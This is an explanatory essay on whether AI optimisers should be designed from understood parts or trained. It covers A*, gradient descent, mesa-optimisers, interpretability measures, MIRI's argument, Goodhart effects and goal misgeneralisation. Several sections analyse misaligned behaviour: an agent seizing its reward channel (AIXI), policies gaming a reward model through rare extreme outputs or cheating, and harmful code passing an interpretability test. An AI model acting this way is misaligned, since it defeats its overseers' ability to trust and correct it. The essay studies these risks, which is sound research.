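# Building optimisers from understood parts instead of training opaque ones

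## Designed and trained optimisers

In artificial intelligence, an optimiser is a process that searches among options for those that score high on some target. A car's route planner, for example, searches among possible routes for a short one. Programmers wrote the planner and can explain why it returns the route it does. For most of the AI systems that now attract attention, engineers instead took a neural network, which is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs were good. Nobody wrote the method the network uses to produce its outputs, and that method may itself include a search.

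Some AI safety researchers think training an opaque optimiser is a poor way to build a powerful system. They believe people can trust such a system only if they designed and understand the process it uses to search for good actions. Others would train the system first and study it afterwards.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define "optimiser" more strictly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies and scores them against a target that it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works internally, whatever its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, because training made them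 accurate without giving them an internal search.

### A* search in a small maze

A good specimen of a designed optimiser is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which finds the cheapest path through a graph, meaning a set of places joined by connections that each have a cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, published it with mazes and telephone routing among the suggested uses. Here is a maze with a start (S), a goal (G) and three walls (#):

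```
3   .  .  .  .
2   .  #  #  .
1   S  .  #  G
    a  b  c  d
```

Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right and costs 1. For any cell n the algorithm computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic, a rule that estimates the cost still to come. The usual heuristic on a grid, and the one in Red Blob Games' *Introduction to the A\* Algorithm* (2014), is the number of columns plus the number of rows between n and the goal, as if there were no walls. The algorithm keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet explored from, and always continues from the open cell with the lowest f.

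There are two moves from the start, a1. Cell b1 is one step from the start and two columns from the goal, so f = 1 + 2 = 3. Cell a2 is also one step from the start, but three columns and one row from the goal, so f = 1 + 4 = 5. The algorithm takes b1 first, but walls block b2 and c1, so it reaches a dead end. It then takes a2, which opens a3 at f = 2 + 5 = 7. The value of f stays at 7 along the top row and down the right-hand side (3 + 4 at b3, 4 + 3 at c3, and so on) to the goal, where it is 7 + 0. The algorithm has stored the previous cell for each cell it reached, so it can trace the seven-step path back from the goal.

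To find the path to a3 instead, the programmer only has to change one line of Red Blob Games' Python code, from `goal = d1` to `goal = a3`. The loop uses this variable both to decide when to stop and to compute the heuristic. Cell a2 now has f = 1 + 1 = 2 and b1 has f = 1 + 3 = 4, so the search goes straight up and finishes without exploring the dead end.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that A* returns a lowest-cost path if h never exceeds the true remaining cost and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. If the search were about to stop with a nine-step path in a maze that has a seven-step one, some cell on the seven-step path would still be open with its correct g. Since h does not overestimate, that cell's f would be at most 7, so the algorithm would continue from there before accepting a goal at f = 9. Counting rows and columns meets the condition because walls can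 only make a path longer. With a heuristic that overestimates, the search often runs faster, but it is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest path and sometimes returns a longer one.

A* needs a programmer to supply the graph, decide what its cells and costs represent, and design a suitable heuristic. This is fairly easy for a street map. Nobody knows how to do it well for recognising a cat in a photograph or answering a legal question, so engineers use training for such tasks.

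### Training by gradient descent

A network's adjustable numbers are its weights. To train it, engineers first choose a loss, a formula that turns the network's performance on a set of examples into one number, where lower is better. They then compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving every weight a small way in the opposite direction reduces the loss:

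new w = w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Konkuk University's *Lab2-1. Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* calls this equation the core of nearly all modern machine-learning optimisation.

The smallest possible case is a network with one weight, w, that multiplies its input, and a single example with input 2 and correct answer 6. With squared error as the loss, L = (2w − 6)² and the gradient is 8w − 24. If w starts at 0, the loss is 36 and the gradient is −24. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the first update moves w to 1.2 and reduces the loss to about 13. The second moves w to 1.92 and reduces the loss to about 4.7. After enough updates, w settles at 3.

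Anyone can see from that result that the output is three times the input. The result is just as easy to read in Google's course page *Linear regression*, where gradient descent finds the best weight and bias by about the thousandth step. Those two numbers are the slope and height of a line. But the largest networks have trillions of weights, and the rule that adjusts them responds only to the loss. Two settings of the weights that perform equally well on the training examples have the same loss, no matter how different their internal computations are. Engineers choose the examples and the overall wiring, such as the number of layers, but not what any particular weight contributes.

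The people who train a network end up with a long list of numbers that behaves well but contains no line like `goal = d1`. In a 2026 survey of attempts to read such networks, the blog Astral Codex Ten uses the phrase "grown, not built". Researchers first hoped to match each neuron to one concept, such as cats or chairs, but soon learned that the networks were not arranged that way. Such systems are opaque, meaning that people can observe what they do but cannot describe how they work well enough to predict what they will do on new inputs.

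### Learned optimisers

Gradient descent is itself an optimiser. It searches the possible settings of a network's weights for one that gives a low loss. Engineers wrote it and can explain each step, but that does not mean they can explain the network it produces, or that the network itself optimises for a low loss.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser. Its search through possible weights could find a network that runs a search of its own, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and choosing the plan with the best one. Such a network is a learned optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek prefix proposed as the opposite of "meta". Its target is whatever happened to produce good behaviour during training, rather than something a programmer wrote. The term means only that the network implements a search algorithm, not that it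 contains a small agent.

Training has no need to produce an optimiser for noughts and crosses, since a few fixed rules play the game perfectly. For a long maze, however, a general procedure for finding paths is much shorter to describe than a list of every turn. A training process with a bias towards simple solutions might therefore arrive at the general procedure, even if the training data contained only one maze.

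Variety pushes the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues sketch why with a little algebra. Measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend over N situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching when it runs uses up c(x) of them. Each situation then receives

(P − c(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To put invented numbers in, let P be 1,000 and c(x) be 50x. With ten situations, a network that does no searching gets 100 bits per situation and one with x = 10 gets only 60. With a thousand situations the first gets 1 bit and the second 10.5. The more varied the world, the more it pays to search on the spot.

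The paper rightly presents this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. For instance, it doesn't address whether gradient descent can reach a working search algorithm at all. Training moves in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none. In 2019, learned search was a theoretical possibility that Hubinger and colleagues expected mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since looked for search inside networks trained on mazes.

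### The outer and inner problems

If training can produce a second optimiser, the target can go wrong in two places. The outer problem is to state the right target, so that the loss or reward matches what people intend. The inner problem is to get the system to pursue that target. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described the outer problem as whether the loss function fits human goals, and the inner problem as whether it fits the objective the model ends up following.

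The 2019 paper again uses a maze as its example. Suppose that training rewards an agent for reaching a door, and that every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent with the inner target "reach a door" and an agent with the inner target "reach something red" receive the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the first agent goes to the door, while the second navigates just as skilfully to the red object. The outer problem had been solved, since rewarding the agent for reaching a door was correct. Neither checking the reward nor testing the agents in a maze with red doors would have revealed the fault.

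A* can also have the outer problem. A programmer might enter the wrong goal cell or forget to add a penalty for a flooded corridor. But A* has no inner problem, because the search uses the same variable that the programmer sets. This is a large part of the appeal of designing the search oneself.

### The call for new foundations, and the rival view

The best-known case for designing optimisers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In its 2018 update, written mostly in the voice of its director, Nate Soares, MIRI said it was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. It wanted these foundations to be "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go".

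Soares argued partly by analogy with evolution, which selected genomes for spreading their genes and had no model of what it was doing. It produced brains that optimise for things merely correlated with spreading genes, which is why humans took up video games, ice cream and birth control. He feared that heavy use of gradient descent would likewise produce an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) whose internal targets differ greatly from its training targets. In MIRI's view, making present systems more robust would not fix this, because a general intelligence built on similar principles would remain "too opaque to align in practice".

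Soares wanted foundations as broadly applicable as gradient descent, which is a great deal to ask. But MIRI did not aim to beat machine learning on speed or efficiency, or to revive the purely symbolic AI of earlier decades, and Soares granted that the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats anytime soon. Outsiders could hardly judge the project's prospects because MIRI kept the technical work private. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that he was unsure why.

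People who hold the rival view can share all of MIRI's worry and still prefer to train the network by whatever method gives a capable system, then find out how it works. They have good reasons. Whoever runs a trained network can, as Astral Codex Ten notes, see every neuron, connection and activation, which is not possible with a brain. Researchers may also not need full understanding if they can find and alter the circuits responsible for, say, dishonesty. Timing matters too, because MIRI itself conceded that people could reach general intelligence by trial and error without clear concepts of what they were doing. If they do, the systems that most need to be understood will be trained ones, and a theory of some other kind of machine will be of limited help. However, the approach has a mixed record. Methods that worked on very small networks disappointed on full-sized ones before newer tools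 revived researchers' hopes.

People who still prefer to start with understood parts have three main routes. Program synthesis automatically searches for a program that meets a specification (a written statement of what the program should do) or fits a set of examples, so the finished optimiser is code that people can read. Neurosymbolic construction keeps explicit structure such as code or logic and trains networks only for the pieces that nobody can write. Similarly, the best Go and chess programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. The third route is to take a trained network as it is, look for a search process inside it, and try to give that process a new target, which amounts to finding the network's own version of the line `goal = d1`.

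## What it means to understand a part, and a system made of parts

People can understand a system in at least three ways, and they can understand A* in all three. A system is readable if a person can follow each of its operations. For example, anyone who can add can follow A*'s scoring rule, f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Someone knows a part's function if they can state what it computes, what its symbols refer to in the world, and when it fails. In the maze, b1 refers to a particular square, and h estimates the remaining steps by counting columns and rows. h fails if the rules change to allow diagonal moves, because one diagonal step crosses both a column and a row, which h counts as two steps.

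Finally, the behaviour of the whole is derivable if someone can work out from the parts what the system will do on untried inputs. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's proof does this for A*, since it covers every maze that meets its conditions.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency of the entire model (simulatability), of its components (decomposability) and of the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) borrows these terms and calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny. It also calls interpretability ill-defined, which seems fair. Simulatability is weaker than derivability, since a person who can calculate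 any single output by hand may still not know any property that all the outputs share.

### A table with a billion rows

A lookup table could pair each of a billion chess positions with a move. A good player could check any one row, but reading them all at one per second, without sleeping, would take almost 32 years. Until then, the player couldn't rule out a blunder in an unread row. If a position has no row, reading the others doesn't help the player choose a move.

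*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) measures understanding by how much it helps in proving that a trained model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about how the model works can only run it on every possible input. Someone who knows how it works can skip most of the cases, so better understanding should give a shorter proof. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of them and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

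The researchers tried this on very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, checking every input would take 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. They found shorter proofs by using what they knew about the network, but their explanations of the parts left small errors with no visible pattern. A worst-case proof has to allow for every such error doing as much harm as it can, so the errors compounded. Fairly good explanations of all the parts may therefore give a poor guarantee about the whole.

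### Wentworth's argument about labels

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for influences. For each node, it stores how probable each value is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In a well-known example, the season influences both rain and lawn sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Many people see these networks as a readable alternative to neural networks.

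John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argues that the labels make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics never uses them. The same code could describe how the season affects his bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect his sleep, and how sleep affects his work the next day. Replacing every label with a random string would not change the results of the calculations.

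Anyone can still read a network without labels and derive the probability of one node from the values of the others, but nobody knows what any node represents. Wentworth thinks this is the main thing to know, because connecting internal symbols to external things is "exactly what interpretability is all about". Researchers who find a neuron that reliably responds to trees have learned what it means. If they find a node called "tree", they still have to check whether it tracks trees, because the label is only a name somebody gave it. Wentworth thinks this check is as hard as it is for a neuron. He even suggests that it is lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody imagines that they understand an unlabelled neuron.

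One commenter proposed a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It is a poor detector, but its author can predict that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because it doesn't robustly track trees. I think most engineers would agree that the commenter has the better case, since a part can work badly and still fail in ways its author can predict.

Other replies accepted the point about labels but not the title. Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, suggested counting unlabelled parameters. A Bayesian network that needs five is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but if the two need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either.

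Another commenter argued that a Bayesian network at least confines the system to a known method of inference. Wentworth partly accepted this. If researchers looked inside a neural network and found it running Bayesian inference on some large network of nodes, that would be a big advance even if they couldn't name the nodes. People who build a Bayesian network directly know the inference method from the start.

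A researcher in probabilistic programming gave the most concrete counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which computes how light forms an image) and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. All three are large symbolic models of some part of the world. There may be nobody who fully understands any one of them, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models.

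Byrnes answered this directly. He agreed that interpretable models can be useful, but doubted that any would be enough for artificial general intelligence. A generally intelligent system would need a model of everything from the usual colour of tyres to which technique to try on a mathematics problem. He expected a program containing that much to lose the clear structure of today's small examples.

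Wentworth answered elsewhere in the discussion that large human-written programs have the same fault. Their variables drift from what they supposedly represent, and many ordinary bugs are examples of this. He granted that the fault is much worse in algorithm-generated systems of the same size. But he thought a fair comparison must allow learning on both sides, because people cannot write by hand everything that deep learning can do.

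The game engine still shows that a system can be large without being opaque. Its programmers decided what each variable would stand for before they wrote the code that used it, and they divided the work so that someone fixing the lighting code doesn't have to know the physics. Symbols made this easier, but most of the understanding came from the people who wrote the engine. A computer searching for code can produce the same kind of symbols without anyone having decided what they mean.

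### Clear programs with opaque products

Evolutionary search is a short program of roughly this form:

```
start with a pool of candidate programs
repeat many times:
    choose some of the best candidates
    make a new candidate from them
    score the new candidate on the examples
    if it scores well, add it to the pool
return the best candidate
```

Every line of the code is clear and has a known function, but all anyone can derive about the program it returns is that the program scored well on the examples.

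FunSearch, a system of this kind from 2023, uses a language model to write the new candidates. Its creators reported that the resulting programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested this claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. In the problem they studied, items arrive one at a time and a rule assigns each one to a bin, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. A common rule, BestFit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it.

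FunSearch produced a program called c12, a list of if-then conditions for packing items of size 20 to 100 into bins of size 150. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 65 units free and another has 80. BestFit chooses the first bin, which leaves 15 units. In c12, a leftover of 15 scores 0.97 and a leftover of 30 scores 0.99, so the item goes into the second bin. An expert can work out why this is sensible. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 will stay empty. In tests with 500 items, c12 did about 2% better than BestFit, but with fewer than 90 it did worse on average.

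Another of FunSearch's programs, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It scores each bin with a formula based on the item's size and the bin's free space, then subtracts the score of whichever bin comes before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could learn no more than this by reading the code, so they ran c14 beside WorstFit, a rule that chooses the emptiest bin, and compared the decisions item by item. Apart from perfect fits, c14 tended to open a new bin whenever WorstFit's choice would have left less than about 20 units free. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. They studied a readable program as they would a black box, and their description was still only approximate.

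Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule with two thresholds. It puts an item in a bin if the fit is very tight, and otherwise uses only bins that will still have plenty of free space. With suitable thresholds, it beat c12 by 0.71% on average and c14 by 0.12%, and all their experiments, including tuning, took a few minutes on a laptop. They admit that knowing something better than BestFit existed may have helped. Even so, an understandable program was available for this problem. FunSearch favours shorter programs among those with the same scores, but it never tests whether a person can understand them, and c14 is hard to understand despite being short.

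Gradient descent is also an understandable program that produces opaque networks. A programmer may know how transistors switch, how they form a processor, how Python code runs on it, and how to write and train a network from scratch, yet have no idea how the trained network recognises a cat. That also depends on the training data and on a very long series of small steps.

### The LINT score

Researchers often claim that programmatic policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation, are interpretable. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) treats interpretability as guaranteed for any policy written in a standard programming language, and leaves user studies to future work. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) more cautiously limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand,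 although greater depth allows stronger policies.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language for adding layers and nodes. Being a program therefore can't be enough to make a policy interpretable. They propose a test called the LINT score, which works as follows:

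1. A language model reads a program and explains it in ordinary language.
2. Another language model checks the explanation for programming jargon. Without this check, the explanation could simply dictate the code, or even the weights of a network.
3. A further language model receives the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program.
4. The researchers compare how the original and the rebuilt program behave.

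For a set of n programs, the score is

LINT = (1/n) · Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction, and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. Since language models give different answers on different runs, Bashir and colleagues generated five reconstructions from each explanation and kept the best result. They used GPT-4 throughout.

The first test used ten simple tasks in C, such as computing factorials and square roots. Each task had a plain program and a winning entry from a contest for code that is as hard to read as possible. GPT-4 rebuilt all the plain programs (a score of 1.0) and none of the contest entries (0.0).

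Bashir and colleagues' other test used MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, with 20 policies synthesised by a computer and 10 written by people. They added lines to each policy that didn't change its behaviour, more at level 2 than at level 1. The table shows how often the original and the reconstruction chose the same action, and how often they got the same result against the same opponent.

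| Policies | Comparison | No added lines | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Synthesised | Same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fell as the number of useless lines increased, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. A different policy picked at random from the synthesised set chose the same action as the original about 73% of the time, and at level 2 a reconstruction from the explanation did no better.

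LINT measures readability, meaning whether one language model can describe a program well enough for another to rebuild it. It doesn't test whether anyone knows when the policy fails, or can derive what it will do in a new situation. In one example, a synthesised policy trained its worker units inside a nested loop, so they got resources before anything else. The reconstruction moved this instruction to the outer loop, where other purchases could come first. The two programs still behaved identically, because at the start of the test matches the player had neither the buildings nor the resources to buy anything else. In a match that began with more of both, they could behave differently. For the same reason, code written to look harmless could get a high score if its harmful behaviour never appeared in the test matches.

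Bashir and colleagues also warn that the score depends on the language model's knowledge, which may differ from the intended reader's. A newer model than GPT-4 might rebuild some of the contest entries, which would raise their scores even though the code was the same. The researchers consider user studies the gold standard. They advise against using LINT as a training target because a system could learn to produce explanations that evade the rules.

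### AIXI and the understanding that safety requires

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It receives observations and numerical rewards from its environment and chooses actions. The definition treats every computer program that fits the agent's experience so far as a possible description of the environment. AIXI follows the plan p that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q)

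where the sum runs over those programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(p, q) is the total future reward if the agent follows p in the environment that q describes. Short programs count for more, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the definition is complete.

Understanding a system lets people find out whether it is safe, but a fully defined system can still be unsafe. In AIXI's definition, "reward" is a number that arrives through an input channel, whatever the designers hoped that number would represent. AIXI would seize control of the channel if that produced more total reward than doing its job. People can derive this from the definition without running anything, and it gives them a good reason not to build such an agent.

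The argument for designed optimisers therefore requires people to be able to derive which target a search will pursue, and which harmful actions it will not take, on inputs that no test has covered. They don't need to predict every action. Someone who could do that would hardly need the system, and even a programmer who knows the code of the chess engine Stockfish usually can't name its next move without running it. The proof about A*, for example, guarantees that the algorithm's path through a new maze will be no longer than necessary, without showing which path it will return.

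Such a proof is useful only if people also know the function of each part. If a map includes a bridge that collapsed last week, A* will still return the shortest path on the map, which may cross that bridge. Someone has to know what the map's symbols refer to and when the map is out of date. Readable code makes this knowledge easier to gain and check but, as c14 shows, can't replace it. For safety purposes, people understand a system when they know what each part does, what it refers to and when it fails, and can derive from this that the whole system will stay within acceptable limits in new situations.

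## The argument that trained optimisers are insecure

A trained optimiser is insecure if nobody can rule out that it will pursue something harmful in a situation no test has covered. MIRI's case for this conclusion, which Nate Soares later developed with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is scattered over essays, interviews and a book. As an argument for designing optimisers instead of training them, it needs five premises:

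1. A strong optimiser exploits any gap between its target and what people wanted.
2. Training selects networks for their behaviour, so it does not fix the target that a network pursues inside.
3. Inspecting the network after training cannot close that gap with enough confidence.
4. Designing the optimiser from understood parts can.
5. Systems designed this way can be powerful enough, soon enough.

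The argument fails if any of these premises is false. Someone who rejects premise 3 can train a system and inspect it afterwards. Someone who rejects premise 5 may agree that designed systems would be safer, but will expect people to use trained ones anyway.

Some mathematics and experiments already bear on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 would best be settled by blind trials in which one team trains hidden targets into networks and another has to find every one by inspection. To support premise 4, somebody would have to build a capable system from understood parts and correctly predict what it will never do, even in situations the designers had not thought of. Testing premise 5 would require comparing designed and trained systems on the same tasks at the same cost, including tasks that nobody can fully specify.

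### What a harder search does to the score

In 2018 MIRI argued that the more optimisation people apply to a problem, the more precisely they have to aim it. Soares made an exception for programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, because they reason only about a board. The worry is about strong optimisers that reason about the real world.

A little probability shows where it comes from. Suppose a system generates some candidate plans, scores each one and carries out the plan with the highest score. The score is imperfect:

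score = value + error

If value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the winning plan's expected score. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each makes up half of a high score.

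| Candidates | Score of the winner | Its value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Searching a hundred times as many plans roughly doubles the amount by which the winning plan's score overestimates its value. But the winning plan's value also roughly doubles, so the larger search was still worth running.

How much value survives depends on how noisy the score is. For bell curves with standard deviations σᵥ for value and σₑ for error, the expected value of a plan with a given score is

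score · σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

If the error has three times the spread of the value, only a tenth of a plan's score reflects its value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then scores about 10.3 but has a value of about 1.0. This is a small gain for such a large search, though still better than picking a plan at random.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when they are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. When two independent draws from such a distribution have a large sum, it is usually because one draw was enormous rather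 than because both were fairly large.

In one of their models of optimisation, the optimiser accepts any option whose score passes a threshold. They prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the average value of accepted options back down to the average for all options. In an invented example, the value is still a standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and has a 1/x² chance of exceeding x. The table compares this with the bell-curve error used before.

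| Score threshold | Average value, bell-curve error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

An error above 20 occurs about once in 400 options, while a value of 20 practically never occurs. So nearly every option that passes a threshold of 20 passes because of its error, and its value is about the same as a random option's. A high threshold gives worse results here than a low one. The result also applies to a system that picks at random among acceptable options instead of choosing the best, which people sometimes suggest as a milder kind of optimiser.

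Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which outputs people will rate highly, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores well. The reward model is sometimes wrong, especially about outputs unlike those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Training looks for the policy (the rule for choosing outputs) that maximises

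average reward − β · KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that, however high an average reward and however small a divergence you choose, some policy achieves both. It does so by producing, very rarely, an output with an extremely high reward. With the same 1/x² tail as before, for example, the original model produces outputs with rewards above 1,000 once in a million times. Raising that to 5 in 1,000 adds at least about 5 to the average reward and about 0.04 to the divergence. Producing outputs with rewards above a million 5 times in a million adds as much to the average reward, but less than 0.0001 to the divergence. If the reward followed a bell curve, producing rewards above 1,000 5 times in 1,000 would add about 2,500 to the divergence. When the reward is heavy-tailed because of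 error and the true value is not heavy-tailed, these policies end up no more useful than the original model.

If error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no ceiling, loosening the penalty lets the value of the best policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models on tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for text that would fool the larger model. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 to the divergence, while raising the average reward by a few hundredths.

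These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but Kwa and colleagues note that heavy tails are common in the real world and could appear in future rewards. They also think error and value are probably not independent in practice. They cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which performance on the true objective began to fall once training had moved the language model too far from its starting point. This would never happen if error and value were independent and both followed bell curves. In a real system, value and error can compete, for instance because words used to flatter a grader are not available for answering the question. Kwa and colleagues sketch a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how extreme each cheat is. If its divergence from the starting point is capped and it already gets a large reward from cheating, it loses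 less reward by lowering the quality of its answers than by cheating less often.

Premise 1 is therefore true in a weaker form than the slogan. A harder search reliably inflates the score of whatever it chooses, but it can still deliver more value, no value, or harm, depending on the tail of the error distribution and on whether error and value trade off against each other.

Premise 1 applies to optimisers however they are made. A route planner that runs A* on estimated travel times will favour roads whose times the map underestimates, and a bigger map contains more such roads. Its designers could cap the scores, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but people who train networks can cap rewards too. Premise 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer designed optimisers. It implies that every gap is harmful, so the case for design rests on the claim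 that trained optimisers have an additional gap.

### The analogy with evolution

Premise 2 starts from the fact that networks which behave alike in training get the same loss, as the door-seeking and red-seeking maze agents would. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how often training produces the wrong network and how wrong that network is likely to be.

Soares and Yudkowsky answer with an analogy to evolution that Soares had used in 2018. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, nobody can read a person's DNA and predict how that person will behave in a wide range of conditions, and engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to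 its behaviour.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food to explain why this matters. A taste for sweet and fatty things led early humans to a healthy diet, but it stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. The difference between what humans pursued and what had helped their ancestors was small until technology gave them new options. Soares expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to carry over to the future about as badly. The analogy connects premise 2 to premise 1, because a mismatch that is harmless in a weak optimiser can become serious when the optimiser has more options to search.

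Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument from evolution. Its proponents say that evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that gradient descent will likewise build some inner process that gains abilities far faster than training adds them. Pope replies that the human leap had a special cause. Nearly everything an animal learns in its life dies with it, and only slight genetic changes reach the next generation. Human culture removed that bottleneck, which gradient descent never had because each update stays in the weights.

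Pope's remarks on goals come closer to premise 2. No individual human learned on the savannah and then moved to the modern world. Modern people learn to love ice cream by eating it, so ancient and modern humans are more like two networks trained on different data than like one network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. This weakens the food example as a forecast of what a trained network will do in new conditions. But the mismatch remains, because selection for spreading genes still produced brains that find sugar rewarding in itself and then learn from that reward.

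*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from analogy, since people often understand the mechanism in the earlier case and find that it does not carry over exactly. This is a fair answer to the claim that evolution offers no evidence, but it leaves open how much evidence a single case involving one species can offer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, and Pope object to another argument for premise 2. According to this counting argument, many inner targets fit the training data and people want only a few of them, so training will probably find a bad one. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning would predict that networks fail on all new data, because the functions that merely fit the training examples vastly outnumber those that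 generalise sensibly. But trained networks generalise well, so gradient descent must strongly favour some solutions over others, and we can learn little about which ones by counting the possibilities. This objection seems right, and it shifts the question from how many bad targets exist to which targets training tends to produce.

Other critics prefer a different biological analogy. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes that training a model for a task is less like raw natural selection and more like breeding animals. Breeders choose which trait to select for, and they have produced fairly docile animals with no theory of the brain. A developer can also build training situations in which the wanted target and its likely rivals lead to different behaviour, which evolution did not do. But breeders still select on what they can observe. If the analogy holds, a good outcome is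 more likely, though the mechanism that premise 2 describes is the same.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals to betray, and that direct evidence about how trained systems generalise has superseded the analogy. The first objection matters less than it appears to, since Soares can replace "goal" with "selection criterion". The second is stronger, because even poor experiments on neural networks are more relevant to neural networks than an analogy with evolution is.

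### A coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

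Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Developers can break an unwanted correlation like this if they have thought of it, so Premise 2 matters most for the correlations that nobody has thought of.

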